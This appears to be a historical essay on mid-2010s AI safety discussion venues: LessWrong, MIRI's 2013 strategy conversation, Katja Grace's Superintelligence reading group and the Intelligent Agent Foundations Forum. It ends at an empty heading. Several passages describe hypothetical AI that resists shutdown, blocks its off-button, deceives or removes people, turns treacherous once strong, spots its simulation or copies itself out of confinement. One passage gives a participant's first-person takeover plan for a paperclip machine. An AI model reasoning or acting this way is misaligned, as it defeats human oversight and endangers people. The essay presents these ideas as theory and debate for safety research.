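# Reading groups and online venues of AI safety discussion in the mid-2010s

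## LessWrong, MIRI and the study of AI risk in 2014

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, especially AI that might one day be more capable than the people who build it. In the mid-2010s few people worked on it, and they held much of their public debate on their own websites: a group blog called LessWrong, a weekly online reading group, a small mathematical forum, an explanatory wiki and several personal blogs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, sponsored the reading group and the forum. Most of these writers used thought experiments and mathematics rather than experiments on actual machines. It is less clear how far the venues encouraged this approach.

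### LessWrong

LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a blog that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher at the institute that became MIRI, shared with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky began writing there about human reasoning in November 2006. He had previously run a mailing list called SL4, where, according to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, the other members' reasoning often exasperated him. He left the list to work on AI safety directly, made less progress than he wanted, and decided to teach the thinking skills he believed the problem required, partly to find and train new researchers.

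His posts, grouped into "sequences" meant to be read in order, became LessWrong's first material in February 2009. A trial version that month let its makers see how threading and voting would affect the tone of the comments, and they opened posting to others on 5 March, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community*. Threading places each reply beneath the comment it answers, so two people can argue at length without interrupting other conversations.

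Trike Apps, a Melbourne consultancy, built LessWrong on Reddit's open-source code. Readers voted posts and comments up or down, and a user's karma was the total of the votes on their writing. The two main sections were Main, for long, finished posts on core subjects, and Discussion, for links, questions and half-formed ideas. Under the rules in *About Less Wrong* (Yudkowsky, 2009), a vote on a Main post counted for ten points and a vote on a Discussion post or a comment for one, so an author whose Main post finished five votes below zero lost 50 points. Users needed 20 points to post in Main and 2 to post in Discussion, and could cast downvotes only up to four times their own karma. The software collapsed any comment that fell to −3, so most readers never saw it or the replies under it. Editors promoted the best Main posts to the front page.

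LessWrong Wiki's *FAQ* asked users to upvote whatever improved their picture of the world, even if they disagreed with it, and partly prohibited discussing politics. It welcomed contrarian posts from people who had done their homework, and listed a few claims that needed a great deal of it, including that one's god exists and that one has an easy way to make superintelligent AI safe. A newcomer with a simple fix for AI risk was therefore likely to be downvoted unless they first read several years of archives.

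Even regular contributors were unsure what standards posts had to meet. In *What is the Main/Discussion distinction, and what should it be?*, Hallquist quoted the prolific contributor Yvain (Scott Alexander), who had called writing for LessWrong a chore because it required careful references, airtight reasoning and hardly any jokes. Another user replied that editors had promoted his own sketchy, joke-filled posts. Yudkowsky felt free to move a Main post to Discussion if its score stayed under 5. Hallquist, the site's top contributor that month, had not known about this rule.

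LessWrong had more than 15,000 page views a day at its peak, between 2011 and 2013, but by 2014 some of its best-known writers were already posting elsewhere. AI was one of many subjects there. One reason MIRI gave in *Welcome!* for opening its own forum was that research on making AI safe had "never been entirely on topic" at LessWrong.

### MIRI

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded MIRI in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its declared mission was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. By "Friendly", the founders meant that the machine's goals would be good for people and stay that way. For most of its first decade or so, the institute also built a community, taught rationality and held public conferences. In 2013, under executive director Luke Muehlhauser,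 it gave up most of these activities for mathematical research.

Much of this research went on out of public view, so the public posts of the period are only part of the record. MIRI invited mathematicians and programmers to workshops. One in November 2012 led to Paul Christiano's work on how a formal system might describe its own truth using probabilities instead of certainty. A closed email group also discussed decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. Many early users of MIRI's later forum came from that group, according to MIRI's *Welcome, new contributors!*, and others had written on the same subjects at LessWrong.

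### Reasoning about machines that did not exist

AI systems of the time offered little opportunity to study AI risk directly. In October 2013 MIRI's staff met three outside critics to discuss its strategy, and the edited transcript (MIRI 2014) includes a fair amount of discussion about what programs could then do. One participant called neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting many internal weights, "the hottest thing around", while Yudkowsky had thought that they "lost". Programs had learned to play Super Mario by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward for success. Others could watch a person drive and infer how much the driver minded bumpy or slippery ground, provided that somebody had first labelled the types of road. One critic guessed that Google might match human vision in ten or twenty years.

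None of these programs could plan against its makers or rewrite itself. Yudkowsky was content with nearly all of them at their level of power at the time, though he would have worried about the same algorithms running on a computer the size of the moon. In its welcome to the forum's new contributors, MIRI said it was starting early because failures become more devastating as machines become more capable. It wanted foundations that would still hold for a machine that could outthink its developers and build its own successors. People reasoned about imagined machines of this kind because none existed to test.

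Theory-first researchers study idealised or imagined AI systems by argument and proof, without experiments on existing ones. The standard example is a very capable AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which chooses each action by its expected effect on that number. New evidence would correct its beliefs about the world but would not change its goal, because no fact about the world could show the goal to be mistaken. It would study people closely because they could get in its way, and it would use what it learned to deceive or remove them. It would also resist being switched off, because it could not make paperclips while off. Nobody would have to make self-preservation part of the goal, since it follows from almost any goal. Writers on the subject call such by-products convergent instrumental goals.

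The next step is to turn the story into a technical problem, which Yudkowsky does in the transcript with Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford. Yudkowsky asked him to describe an agent that pursues a goal and can modify itself but has no incentive to remove its shutdown button. Steinhardt first proposed a program that checks an input every thousand instructions and halts if it reads a one. Yudkowsky objected that this was a property of the computer, not of the mind running on it, which would build itself a new computer without the check as soon as it could. Steinhardt then suggested an agent that does as well as possible at its goal subject to the fixed constraint that it shuts down when the signal comes. Yudkowsky answered that such an agent would obey the signal, but would put its own hand in the way if it saw a human hand moving towards the button, and Steinhardt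 agreed.

That is real progress on a question, made without using a computer. But the result depends on the premise that advanced AI will be a single-minded maximiser, and Steinhardt said during the same exchange that he thought this was a bad framework for AI. He also doubted that the full problem was the right one to work on yet, because it depended on solving several other open problems first.

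### The October 2013 conversation

The meeting took place on 27 October 2013. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser spoke for MIRI. The other participants were Steinhardt; Dario Amodei, then a post-doctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford; and Holden Karnofsky, co-chief executive of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky had called the meeting because he, Steinhardt and Amodei kept telling each other that MIRI's strategy was bad. MIRI (2014) published a summary the following January. Steinhardt drafted it, Yudkowsky rewrote his own side, and everyone approved the result.

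They first argued about whether safety has to be built in from the start. Yudkowsky knew of no technique that would take a powerful mind "built of arbitrary stuff" and make it friendly afterwards. He thought the danger lay in the parts of a system that set policy or rewrite the system itself, where one error could permanently distort its purpose, and he was happy to plug in a statistical vision module of the kind Amodei described. Muehlhauser drew a comparison with autopilot software, whose engineers choose a different architecture from the start because they need guarantees about its behaviour. He thought the quickest route to general AI was probably a "massive kluge" of machine learning, which was the wrong architecture for safety. Steinhardt thought the answer was a matter of degree. In his view, the more technical safety work people do, the later in development they can add safety, while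 building it in from the start needs the least technical work but much more persuasion, because the builders must agree to it.

They disagreed more sharply about testing. Yudkowsky trusted a statistical guarantee only under the conditions it assumes. If 1,000 items drawn from a well-mixed barrel are all good, the chance that the next is bad is below one in a thousand (Laplace's rule of succession makes it 1 in 1,002). But a system's behaviour after it becomes superintelligent is not a draw from the same barrel as its earlier behaviour. His example was an AI that had made people smile 10,000 times by making them happy, because it had no other means. Once it could manufacture smiling faces directly, it would cover everything with them. Self-modification added to the risk, because each rewrite could introduce a fatal error. If the chance were an independent one in a thousand each time, only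 about 37 per cent of systems would survive a thousand rewrites. He therefore wanted something close to proof at the core of self-modification, with ordinary probabilistic reasoning around it.

Steinhardt called the smiling-face machine "extraordinarily dysfunctional". He argued that the world changes all the time, and that a design that could not cope with change would fail long before it reached human level. Amodei added that safety and competence might go together, since perhaps most of the AIs that could end the world would first make some crippling mistake about it. Yudkowsky replied that the AI in his example makes no mistake about the world. It knows the difference between happiness and a smile, but its programmers misunderstood what it was after. He argued that false beliefs get corrected because "reality bites back" when a prediction fails, while nothing comparable happens to a wrong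 goal.

This is the best argument on MIRI's side, and it answers the charge of stupidity, but it doesn't settle whether the programmers would miss the problem. Amodei thought that people could look inside a system and examine what it predicted would happen, and he called this question of transparency the linchpin of the whole debate. Yudkowsky partly agreed. He said that if friendly AI turned out much easier than he expected, easy transparency would be the reason, but that AI researchers had always put performance first and understanding second. For a book chapter, he had once made up an example of a bank whose neural network rejected black applicants without being given their race, and he said something similar later happened. Steinhardt replied that performance and understanding advance together, because nobody can get a program to work without debugging it.

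Karnofsky wanted to postpone much of the theoretical work. He thought friendly AI was too hard to solve without better AI tools, and that the right laboratory was one "where you're able to poke your AI". Yudkowsky feared that such tools might arrive too late to be used.

The last dispute was about who was suited to the work. In Yudkowsky's experience, nearly everyone who proposed a scheme for friendly AI failed to attack it as a computer-security expert would. He also believed that MIRI had to get a problem at least half solved before outsiders could take it up. Its best-known problem, the Löbian obstacle, concerns a formal reasoner's difficulty in trusting a successor that reasons the same way. Yudkowsky said that it might not be an obstacle to AI at all, but he valued it because it was clearly defined enough for other people to start on. Steinhardt had heard him say several times that it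 was not a big obstacle, and had assumed he meant a minor one. Steinhardt was more excited by the question of how a machine could learn what people want, and he doubted that mathematicians had the best mix of skills for the work.

Amodei held that academics need only a clear description in English and a reason to care. Karnofsky thought the task was too big for a team that Yudkowsky trained himself. He thought it needed a field the size of string theory, and that MIRI should be talking to people who worked on AI. Muehlhauser objected that he spent his working days engaging academics, and that technical problems interested them more than strategy did. He was also using the workshops to draw strong mathematicians into strategic questions, through a reading group on the draft of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. MIRI's public reading group took up the book in 2014.

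Neither side had much evidence on this last point. Amodei noticed that Yudkowsky's examples of other people's poor thinking all came from friendly AI, a field that hardly existed, and Karnofsky admitted that his own claim, that good academics would do well once they cared, was untestable too. Steinhardt returned to the subject in a conversation with Muehlhauser on 21 January 2014, which MIRI (2014) published in paraphrase. He now thought that cultural distance from other researchers was perhaps a bigger problem for MIRI than the difficulty of its ideas. He would start from badly engineered software and the growing reliance on autonomous systems, and ask how to avoid unacceptable errors. Muehlhauser said that he had once drafted a similar piece called "Trustworthy autonomous programs", and that some people were not excited about the framing.

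## The Superintelligence reading group, 2014–2015

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in the United States at the start of September 2014. Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, argued that machines might far surpass people at almost every mental task, and that people might get only one chance to control such a machine. On 31 August MIRI (2014) announced an online reading group for anyone who wanted to ask questions and discuss the book's ideas. Katja Grace ran the group in LessWrong's Discussion section. She worked with MIRI and with AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI.

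Muehlhauser's earlier group on the draft had been more selective. In the October 2013 conversation that MIRI published, he said he was recruiting for it from the technical workshops. Grace's group was open to anyone, including people who had already finished the book and people who had no time to read it, because she would summarise each part.

She posted at about 6 p.m. Pacific time every Monday from 15 September 2014 to 30 March 2015, including over Christmas, for a total of 29 posts. Each post usually covered half a chapter, and participants discussed it in the comments. She also meant to turn her notes into a final reading guide to the book, including participants' comments if they gave permission.

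### The weekly post

The first post, *Superintelligence Reading Group* (Grace, 2014), covered pages 1 to 18. Grace began with a summary in short points, most with page numbers. In these pages Bostrom argues that economic growth has sped up sharply before, perhaps with the farming and industrial revolutions, so another jump is plausible and AI might cause it. He then reviews the history of AI research, in which programs did well at board games that people find demanding but were bad at recognising objects, which people do easily.

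Her notes ran longer than the summary, and she used them to question terms the book relies on. "Human-level AI" might mean a machine that can do a person's work at any price, or one that can do it for a person's wage, and the social effects would be very different. Farm machinery long ago met the test of replacing most workers, since almost everyone used to farm, and a microscope might meet the test of being worth more to a company than an employee is.

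Another note discussed economic growth over the last few thousand years, during which the growth rate seems to have risen roughly in proportion to the size of the economy. Under that rule, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250, so the economy becomes infinite after 2,000 years. Grace pointed out that the trend of the thousand years to 1950 put that date in the late twentieth century, and added that the time since 1950 "has been strange apparently."

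After the notes, the posts listed research questions for anyone who wanted to go further, such as how investment in AI had changed over time, and then gave the reading for the following week. Grace posted each discussion question as a separate comment so that it could start its own thread. Some later posts also had a section called "Another view", in which she quoted at length from someone who disagreed with Bostrom.

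For week 2, on forecasts, Grace did some research of her own. The surveys Bostrom used gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of human-level AI. In *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* (Grace, 2014), she compared surveys like these with MIRI's collection of public predictions and found a similar median. When she compared similar groups of people, the survey dates were 0 to 23 years later than the public ones. She had expected such a gap because people seldom write books predicting that exciting developments are a long way off. Researchers who worked specifically on general AI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers, which could reflect either bias or better knowledge. She called this work rough and said she mainly wanted to show that people could gather evidence on such questions with little effort.

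Grace asked in one of that week's prompts which date a forecaster would name if he cared only about his own interests. A participant who knew finance replied that bank economists face similar temptations, but that most of them forecast no more than five years ahead. Another misread the question as asking when AI ought to arrive, and a third explained it. Grace had warned everyone to expect this mixture of levels, and had told them to look for a better thread if one seemed too basic or too hard.

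### How the schedule divided the book

Weeks 1 and 2 covered the history of AI and forecasts. Weeks 3 to 5 covered the forms superintelligence might take and the routes to it, such as programming it, copying a human brain in software and improving people biologically. In weeks 6 to 8, the group asked how fast a machine could go from human level to far beyond it, whether the first project to get there would gain a lead nobody could overcome, and which skills would matter most.

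Weeks 9 to 12 covered Bostrom's argument that superintelligence could be dangerous. He claims that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, and that most goals lead to convergent instrumental goals such as self-preservation. He also describes a "treacherous turn", in which a machine might behave well while it is weak and turn on its makers once it is strong. In weeks 13 to 16 the group discussed ways of limiting what a machine can do or shaping what it wants, and compared machines that only answer questions with machines that carry out orders or act freely. In weeks 17 to 19 it considered a world with many powerful AIs. Weeks 20 to 25 covered which values to give a machine and how to instill them, and the last four weeks covered what people should do in the meantime.

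Only the first week's reading dealt mainly with existing programs. For nearly everything else, participants had to reason about hypothetical machines, and they were already arguing in the first week's comments about whether such reasoning could work.

### Owls and sparrows

Bostrom opens the book with an unfinished fable about some sparrows who decide to find an owl's egg and raise the chick as a helper. One sparrow thinks they should learn to tame owls first, but most of the flock flies off to look for an egg. The few who stay behind try to work out how to tame an owl without having one to practise on.

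One participant, John_Maxwell, thought the sparrows who stayed behind had the wrong plan. He said they should raise young owls, commit themselves to killing each one before it grew too large, and learn to control owls by experimenting on many of them. He compared research without an owl to zoology without animals. Muehlhauser, who posted as lukeprog, asked whether all the sparrows would be so cautious. He also gave examples of research done without the thing being studied. Physicists studied quantum computing without quantum computers, Turing learned a lot about computers before any existed, and NASA analysed its Mars rovers at length although it could not test them on Mars. The computer scientist Butler Lampson wrote about covert channels, hidden ways for a program to leak information, decades before anyone exploited them.

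Muehlhauser's examples show that theory can come first, but most of them involved an advantage that AI safety lacked. Quantum physicists and NASA's engineers had well-tested laws to calculate from, and Turing was writing about machines he had defined himself. Nobody had comparable laws for how a very capable mind behaves. Muehlhauser had also used the Mars comparison in October 2013, when Steinhardt objected that a rover's designers benefit from a restricted environment, because space has so little in it. Lampson's work is the closest to AI safety, since he worked out in advance how a program might get round its restrictions.

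John_Maxwell's plan also has a weakness, because it works only if a young owl's behaviour is a fair guide to an adult's and the sparrows can tell when to stop. Bostrom doubts both because of the treacherous turn, which the group did not reach until week 11. A participant called gallabytes gave a different answer, writing that people will build an AI from scratch, so if all goes well it will be tame from the start. MIRI hoped for that result, but gallabytes didn't explain how to achieve it without practice.

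gallabytes also ran the only experiment in the thread. He had praised the fable as a very clean introduction to AI risk, which would show even a complete stranger to the subject where the book was going. Then he gave it to some acquaintances, along with the book's title, and edited his comment to report what happened. Most of them came nowhere near the intended message, and were much more likely to read it as a story about the futility of bending nature to human whims. He didn't say how many people he had asked, and acquaintances are hardly a random sample. Even so, a small test overturned an opinion that the other readers had voted up to 19 points.

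In the same week, NxGenSentience asked why the first human-level machines could not stay at human level, and suggested that their designers could store the programs on chips that cannot be rewritten, leave out any radio link, and lock up the replacement power cells. leplen replied that anyone who knew enough to reach human level would probably know enough to go further. He also said that such a machine could copy itself as software onto an ordinary computer. Sebastian_Hagen added that military and economic rivals would not all agree to stop. leplen's second objection is typical of the group in that he considered a safety measure from the machine's position and looked for a way around it.

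Some threads drew on better evidence. *Superintelligence 5* (Grace, 2014) was about how much a collective intelligence gains from more members. PhilGoetz said he had measured science and technology with four lists of significant advances, and that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. Someone who asked whether this research was online was told that it was not, and to check their email. PhilGoetz blamed organisation, since a field can read and absorb only so much. Others thought that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One of them, who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, wrote that the first experiments were fairly simple, but that within a few years a publishable paper required a delicate stack of several layers with wires in exact positions. Another participant complained that each explanation fitted the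 known facts and seemed obvious to someone.

### Ten paperclips

Week 12 covered malignant failures, which involve human extinction and so allow no second try. *Superintelligence 12* (Grace, 2014) summarised the kinds that Bostrom describes. A machine might satisfy the wording of its goal in a way nobody wanted, or turn most of the world's resources into infrastructure for reaching it. It might also mistreat simulated people who are detailed enough to suffer.

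Even a modest goal can lead a machine to keep building infrastructure without limit. Suppose a machine's only goal is that ten paperclips exist. It makes them, counts them and is 99.99 per cent sure of the number. A recount, or a better camera, would make it slightly surer. The goal gives the machine no reason to save metal, energy or time, so checking again is always better than stopping. One of the reading group's prompts asked participants for a goal that would make a machine produce a set number of paperclips and then do nothing.

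They offered several proposals. One would cap the energy the machine could use, and another would have it accept being 89 to 95 per cent certain. The boldest was an instruction in plain English to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing people, otherwise disturbing the world, or preventing it from going on as usual. The person who proposed it argued that no harmful reading was possible, since any harm would stop the world from going on as usual. He knew that nobody gives an AI its goals in English, but he thought a programmer who could specify "ten paperclips" should be able to specify the rest.

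One participant pointed out in reply that making paperclips disturbs the world by at least a few grams of metal, so the ban could apply only afterwards. In that case the machine might kill everyone first to avoid interference. Another participant then wrote out the machine's reasoning in the first person. It cannot be certain that it has made ten paperclips, and its goal sets no penalty for taking longer or using more resources. If it starts work now, someone nearby may stop it. If it tries to take over the planet, humanity may stop it, but perhaps that is less likely. With a 5 per cent chance of interruption and a 3 per cent chance of a failed takeover, for example, the takeover is the better plan. Ages later, an armoured factory with many backups makes exactly ten paperclips, and then the factory and the machine shut down permanently. The participant admitted that the probabilities might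 not favour a takeover, but thought they were more likely to if the machine was powerful from the beginning.

A participant proposes a goal, and the others imagine a machine that cares about nothing else and look for the worst plan the wording allows. As with a counterexample in mathematics, a single case is enough to refute the proposal. The method takes little effort and catches mistakes that a well-meaning designer would miss. In this case, though, the machine that took over the world was following a weaker goal than the one proposed, which ruled out killing people or disturbing the world at any stage. Neither reply addressed the claim that the second half of the instruction is no harder to specify than the first. One answer is that a paperclip is a piece of bent wire and fairly easy to check for, while checking that the world is "going on as usual" requires a view of what would have happened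 otherwise and of which differences matter. So the author had not found a safe goal, though his critics had not shown that his wording would fail.

The method also assumes that the machine is a maximiser, and this assumption drew the sharpest objection that week. The objection came in response to "Another view", an excerpt from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thought that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and that being clever is different from wanting something. One participant partly agreed, but said the issue was whether to build a mind around a single objective at all. He argued that people settle for an option that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, and that investors weigh risk against return rather than optimising a single number. He said a sensible designer would do the same, and told the group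 in capital letters to drop the paperclip maximisers. Another participant replied that natural selection had made human minds messy, and that somebody writing a mind from scratch could well give it one objective, though neither participant could cite a machine that settled the question.

Someone else wrote an imaginary dialogue between Pinker and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher known for his work on convergent instrumental goals. Pinker cites the long decline in violence. Omohundro replies that we can learn little from past trends about a kind of mind that has never existed, and Pinker calls this a leap of faith.

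The group also discussed a prompt about whether researchers could watch would-be disasters more than once by running experiments on an AI in a limited, simulated world. One participant suggested nesting simulations so that the innermost AI would never know whether it had reached the real world or when to turn treacherous. Another thought the AI would soon find out, for example by holding one mirror up to another, since simulated light stops after a fixed number of reflections. Somebody replied that this would help only an AI that knew what real physics looked like. Another participant said the idea deserved its own thread, then a proposal and a research team. He wanted an alarm that sent a single bit out of the simulation when something went wrong, but had no idea how to build one.

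### Participation

LessWrong's *Reading Group* page lists every weekly post with its comments and points.

| Week | Reading | Comments | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Past developments and present capabilities | 233 | 43 |
| 2 | Forecasting AI | 109 | 17 |
| 3 | AI and uploads | 139 | 17 |
| 4 | Biological cognition, brain–computer interfaces, organisations | 139 | 14 |
| 5 | Forms of superintelligence | 114 | 22 |
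| 6 | Intelligence explosion kinetics | 68 | 15 |
| 7 | Decisive strategic advantage | 60 | 24 |
| 8 | Cognitive superpowers | 96 | 14 |
| 9 | Orthogonality of intelligence and goals | 80 | 14 |
| 10 | Instrumentally convergent goals | 33 | 13 |
| 11 | The treacherous turn | 50 | 16 |
| 12 | Malignant failure modes | 51 | 15 |
| 13 | Capability control methods | 48 | 14 |
| 14 | Motivation selection methods | 28 | 9 |
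| 15 | Oracles, genies and sovereigns | 30 | 11 |
| 16 | Tool AIs | 38 | 12 |
| 17 | Multipolar scenarios | 38 | 9 |
| 18 | Life in an algorithmic economy | 52 | 10 |
| 19 | Post-transition formation of a singleton | 35 | 12 |
| 20 | The value-loading problem | 21 | 9 |
| 21 | Value learning | 33 | 12 |
| 22 | Emulation modulation and institutional design | 11 | 13 |
| 23 | Coherent extrapolated volition | 98 | 15 |
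| 24 | Morality models and "do what I mean" | 47 | 13 |
| 25 | Components list for acquiring values | 12 | 11 |
| 26 | Science and technology strategy | 21 | 14 |
| 27 | Pathways and enablers | 21 | 15 |
| 28 | Collaboration | 21 | 13 |
| 29 | Crunch time | 27 | 14 |

The group's discussions drew 1,753 comments in total, 42 per cent of them in the first five weeks. The last five weeks averaged about 20 comments each. These figures overstate how much participants wrote, because they include Grace's own comments. She wrote a little over 40 of the 233 comments in week 1, when about 45 named accounts took part. In week 29, six or seven of the 27 comments look like her prompts, which leaves about 20 from participants.

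LessWrong's general loss of activity by then explains only part of the fall. In the March 2015 week when "Pathways and enablers" got 21 comments, the open thread, a weekly page for talk on any subject, got 307, according to the site's archive. People were also still interested in reading groups. A February request for one on Yudkowsky's sequences got 26 points, more than any of Grace's weekly posts after the first.

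Votes on the posts fell much less than comments did. Week 2 has 17 points and week 27 has 15, although week 2 drew five times as many comments. This is weak evidence, since readers can vote on old posts years later, but it is consistent with people continuing to read after they stopped commenting. A weekly schedule makes that likely, because anyone who falls behind on the book has less and less to add. By week 10, Grace was telling people who had fallen behind not to be discouraged.

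The number of comments also depended on the subject. Week 22 covered how to design institutions for software copies of brains, which few LessWrong regulars had opinions on, and it drew 11 comments. Week 23 drew 98. Its topic was coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, and the regulars already had opinions on it.

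Participants also had little to do with their ideas once they had written them down. Jeff_Alexander found the summaries clear and could not see what to change, and someone replied with a list of suggestions. He liked the idea of research questions that would take an afternoon rather than a PhD, and asked for at least one. He also liked quizzes, because tests help people study. He was less sure about an online meeting, since he didn't usually take part live on Mondays, and he thought an expert interview went beyond the purpose of a reading group. In week 12 somebody proposed a wiki page to collect the group's best ideas, offered one of Christiano's from week 3 as the first entry, and asked for more, but nobody replied.

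### The last week

The final reading was Bostrom's last chapter, on what to do. He recommends working on urgent questions, including AI safety, and postponing those that can wait. He compares humanity to children holding the triggers of a bomb. For "Another view", *Superintelligence 29* (Grace, 2015) used an interview with Andrew Ng, chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, who had taught AI at Stanford and worked on it at Google.

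Ng saw no path from the software he was building to software that turns evil. He thought, with good reason, that human-level AI required significantly different algorithms. Translation programs had been trained on nearly every text that exists in both English and Chinese, far more than anybody could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it, so human learning must work differently. Evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years off, and he did not work on preventing it for the same reason he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He worried more about machines displacing workers.

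One participant found Ng's comparison to overpopulation on Mars somewhat reasonable for technical work, which is harder while nobody knows how human-level AI will function. But he argued that, unlike overpopulation, the moment when work on AI safety becomes possible might be hard to notice and might come too late. He suggested a position that a sceptical researcher could easily accept: the work can wait for now, but it should start once AI passes some agreed test or expert opinion puts human-level AI within a set number of years. Ng could keep his doubts under this proposal, but he would have to say what would change his mind. In the only other reply, someone accused Ng of wanting to colonise Mars to relieve overpopulation on Earth, which he had not said.

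Grace also asked what people thought of the group. One participant said they had nothing of value to add but found the summaries and alternative views useful. Another thanked her for her insights and planned to come back to reread parts and follow the links. A third loved the idea of the group but thought Bostrom had got lost in his own logic. A fourth complained that he had taken only a few pages to dismiss the prospect of many AIs keeping one another in check. Another asked for a good short summary of the case for caring about AI risk. Nobody could name one after 29 weeks of the group, but someone offered his own essay on the long-term future, though he wasn't sure it was good or short.

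The final reading guide does not seem to have come out. The group followed MIRI's preliminary version to the end, and Grace joked in the last post about its "mysterious 30th section", for which the book had no chapter left. Results of the *Superintelligence reading group survey* do not seem to be public either, although the blank form is still online. Its questions cover whether people kept up with the reading, how useful they found the group on a scale from 0 to 5, which parts of the posts they liked most, and whether they commented usually, occasionally or never. The answers might have shown how many people read without commenting.

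The weekly posts stayed on LessWrong and served some of the same purposes as the guide. People writing about AI risk later linked to them to explain Bostrom's terms, and one linked to the week 12 post as late as October 2025.

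## The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, 2015–2018

The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum (IAFF) was a website for mathematical research on AI safety. MIRI opened it to the public on 18 March 2015. Anyone could read it, but only members could post freely, and moderators could close discussions that strayed too far from MIRI's research problems.

### Why MIRI wanted its own site

People working on these problems had previously used the closed email group on decision theory or posted on LessWrong. According to a comment under *New forum for MIRI research*, the announcement on LessWrong, academics whom MIRI sent there wondered why the site that hosted work on decision theory also hosted discussions of polyamory, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and Harry Potter. The interest in Harry Potter was partly due to Yudkowsky, who had spent years writing a very long Harry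 Potter story that taught rationality. Steinhardt had warned Muehlhauser about cultural distance from other researchers in January 2014, and a site with only research on it was an easy way to reduce that distance.

MIRI researcher Benja Fallenstein had another reason, which appears in MIRI's first welcome to invited users in late 2014. MIRI had results that it had not written up. The mathematics was not especially hard to explain, but a stand-alone report also had to explain why anyone would want such a result. A short post would be enough for readers who already knew the background assumptions.

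These two aims were hard to meet together. An academic visiting the new forum would find nothing about Harry Potter, but the posts were written for people who had followed the subject for years. Within days of the launch, Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire, who all worked with MIRI, wrote three digests to help newcomers. Each summarised recent work on one group of topics and linked to the original posts.

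### Name, software and membership

Vladimir Slepnev, who wrote regularly about decision theory, helped get the forum started. Fallenstein, Elliott Jin and Alice Monday wrote the code and put it on GitHub so that others could help. The software was minimal and a little rough, but it could display mathematical notation.

The forum had no name at first. *A forum for researchers to publicly discuss safety issues in advanced AI* asked for opinions on several candidates. Four were variants on "exploratory engineering", which means analysing machines that nobody can build yet, and had abbreviations such as FEEAI and XAIRF. The others were AI Foundations Forum, Reflective Agents Research Forum and the name eventually chosen, Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum. The organisers wanted to avoid "friendly" and "normative" because these words might suggest that they thought of AI in human terms, hated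 technology or were moral philosophers.

Invited users posted on the site for several months before the launch. MIRI listed eight early posts in its announcement, three by Fallenstein and one each by Slepnev, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Paul Christiano, Nate Soares and LaVictoire.

The founders of MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians, advised the organisers on membership. Under the initial rules, only full members could write posts, comment freely and "Like" others' contributions. Anyone else could sign up with a Facebook account and submit a comment or a link to something they had published elsewhere, such as on their blog. Only the submitter and members could see the contribution until two members had Liked it, after which it became public. Members could reply after the first Like, but their replies stayed hidden until the second. The administrators would give full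 membership to newcomers who linked to good original work of their own.

LessWrong showed contributions by default and relied on readers to hide the bad ones, whereas on the IAFF an outsider's contribution stayed hidden from everyone else until two members approved it. This kept crowds out of the mathematicians' discussions, but it also meant that an outsider's unfashionable idea could go unseen.

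### MIRI's technical agenda

The forum's subject matter came from MIRI's research programme. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein set out this programme as a list of open problems. They call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, and they argue that some of the theory for building one can and should be developed before the system itself.

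Among other examples, Soares and Fallenstein cite an experiment that Bird and Layzell published in 2002. Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, which breeds and selects designs, to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation with only the parts that seemed relevant could not have produced this solution. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that testing is not enough for a machine that might find plans its makers never imagined. The example is slightly odd for a theory-first programme, because the result was discovered by running a physical machine.

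They want a formal understanding as well as tests, which means knowing exactly what problem a system is supposed to solve and why the practical system should be expected to solve it. Nobody can explain why the system should work before it exists, so they propose to start by defining the problem.

MIRI used chess as an analogy for its research. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that follows every possible move and reply to the end of the game, then works backwards to find the best move. The full tree of moves is far too large to build, but an engineer who has the idea of it can explain why a program that looks only a few moves ahead might play well. MIRI wanted to provide something like Shannon's tree for general intelligence.

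Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that people could make progress on immediately and that few others were studying. A solution also had to help make AI safe, as opposed to merely capable, and the problem had to be one that nobody could safely leave to an AI. They left out program verification, for example, because it was important but already had plenty of researchers. Their six topics were:

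- Realistic world-models: how can an agent learn about a world that contains the agent itself, and find the things its goals refer to in that world?
- Decision theory: how should an agent work out what would happen if it did something that it will not in fact do?
- Logical uncertainty: what probability should an agent give to a claim that it could settle by calculation, but has not had time to?
- Vingean reflection: how can an agent trust a successor that is cleverer than itself, and whose choices it therefore cannot predict?
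- Corrigibility: what kind of agent would let its makers correct it?
- Value learning: how could a machine learn what people value, given that they cannot write it down?

Two identical programs illustrate the problem in decision theory. Each can cooperate or betray the other, and betrayal scores higher whatever the other does. If a program holds the other's choice fixed while considering its own, it betrays, and so does its copy. But the two programs cannot choose differently, so each would do better by cooperating. A good theory has to account for this, and also for cases where the second program is written in another language or behaves the same way only 98 per cent of the time, but nobody had such a theory.

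### The dispute over the topic rule

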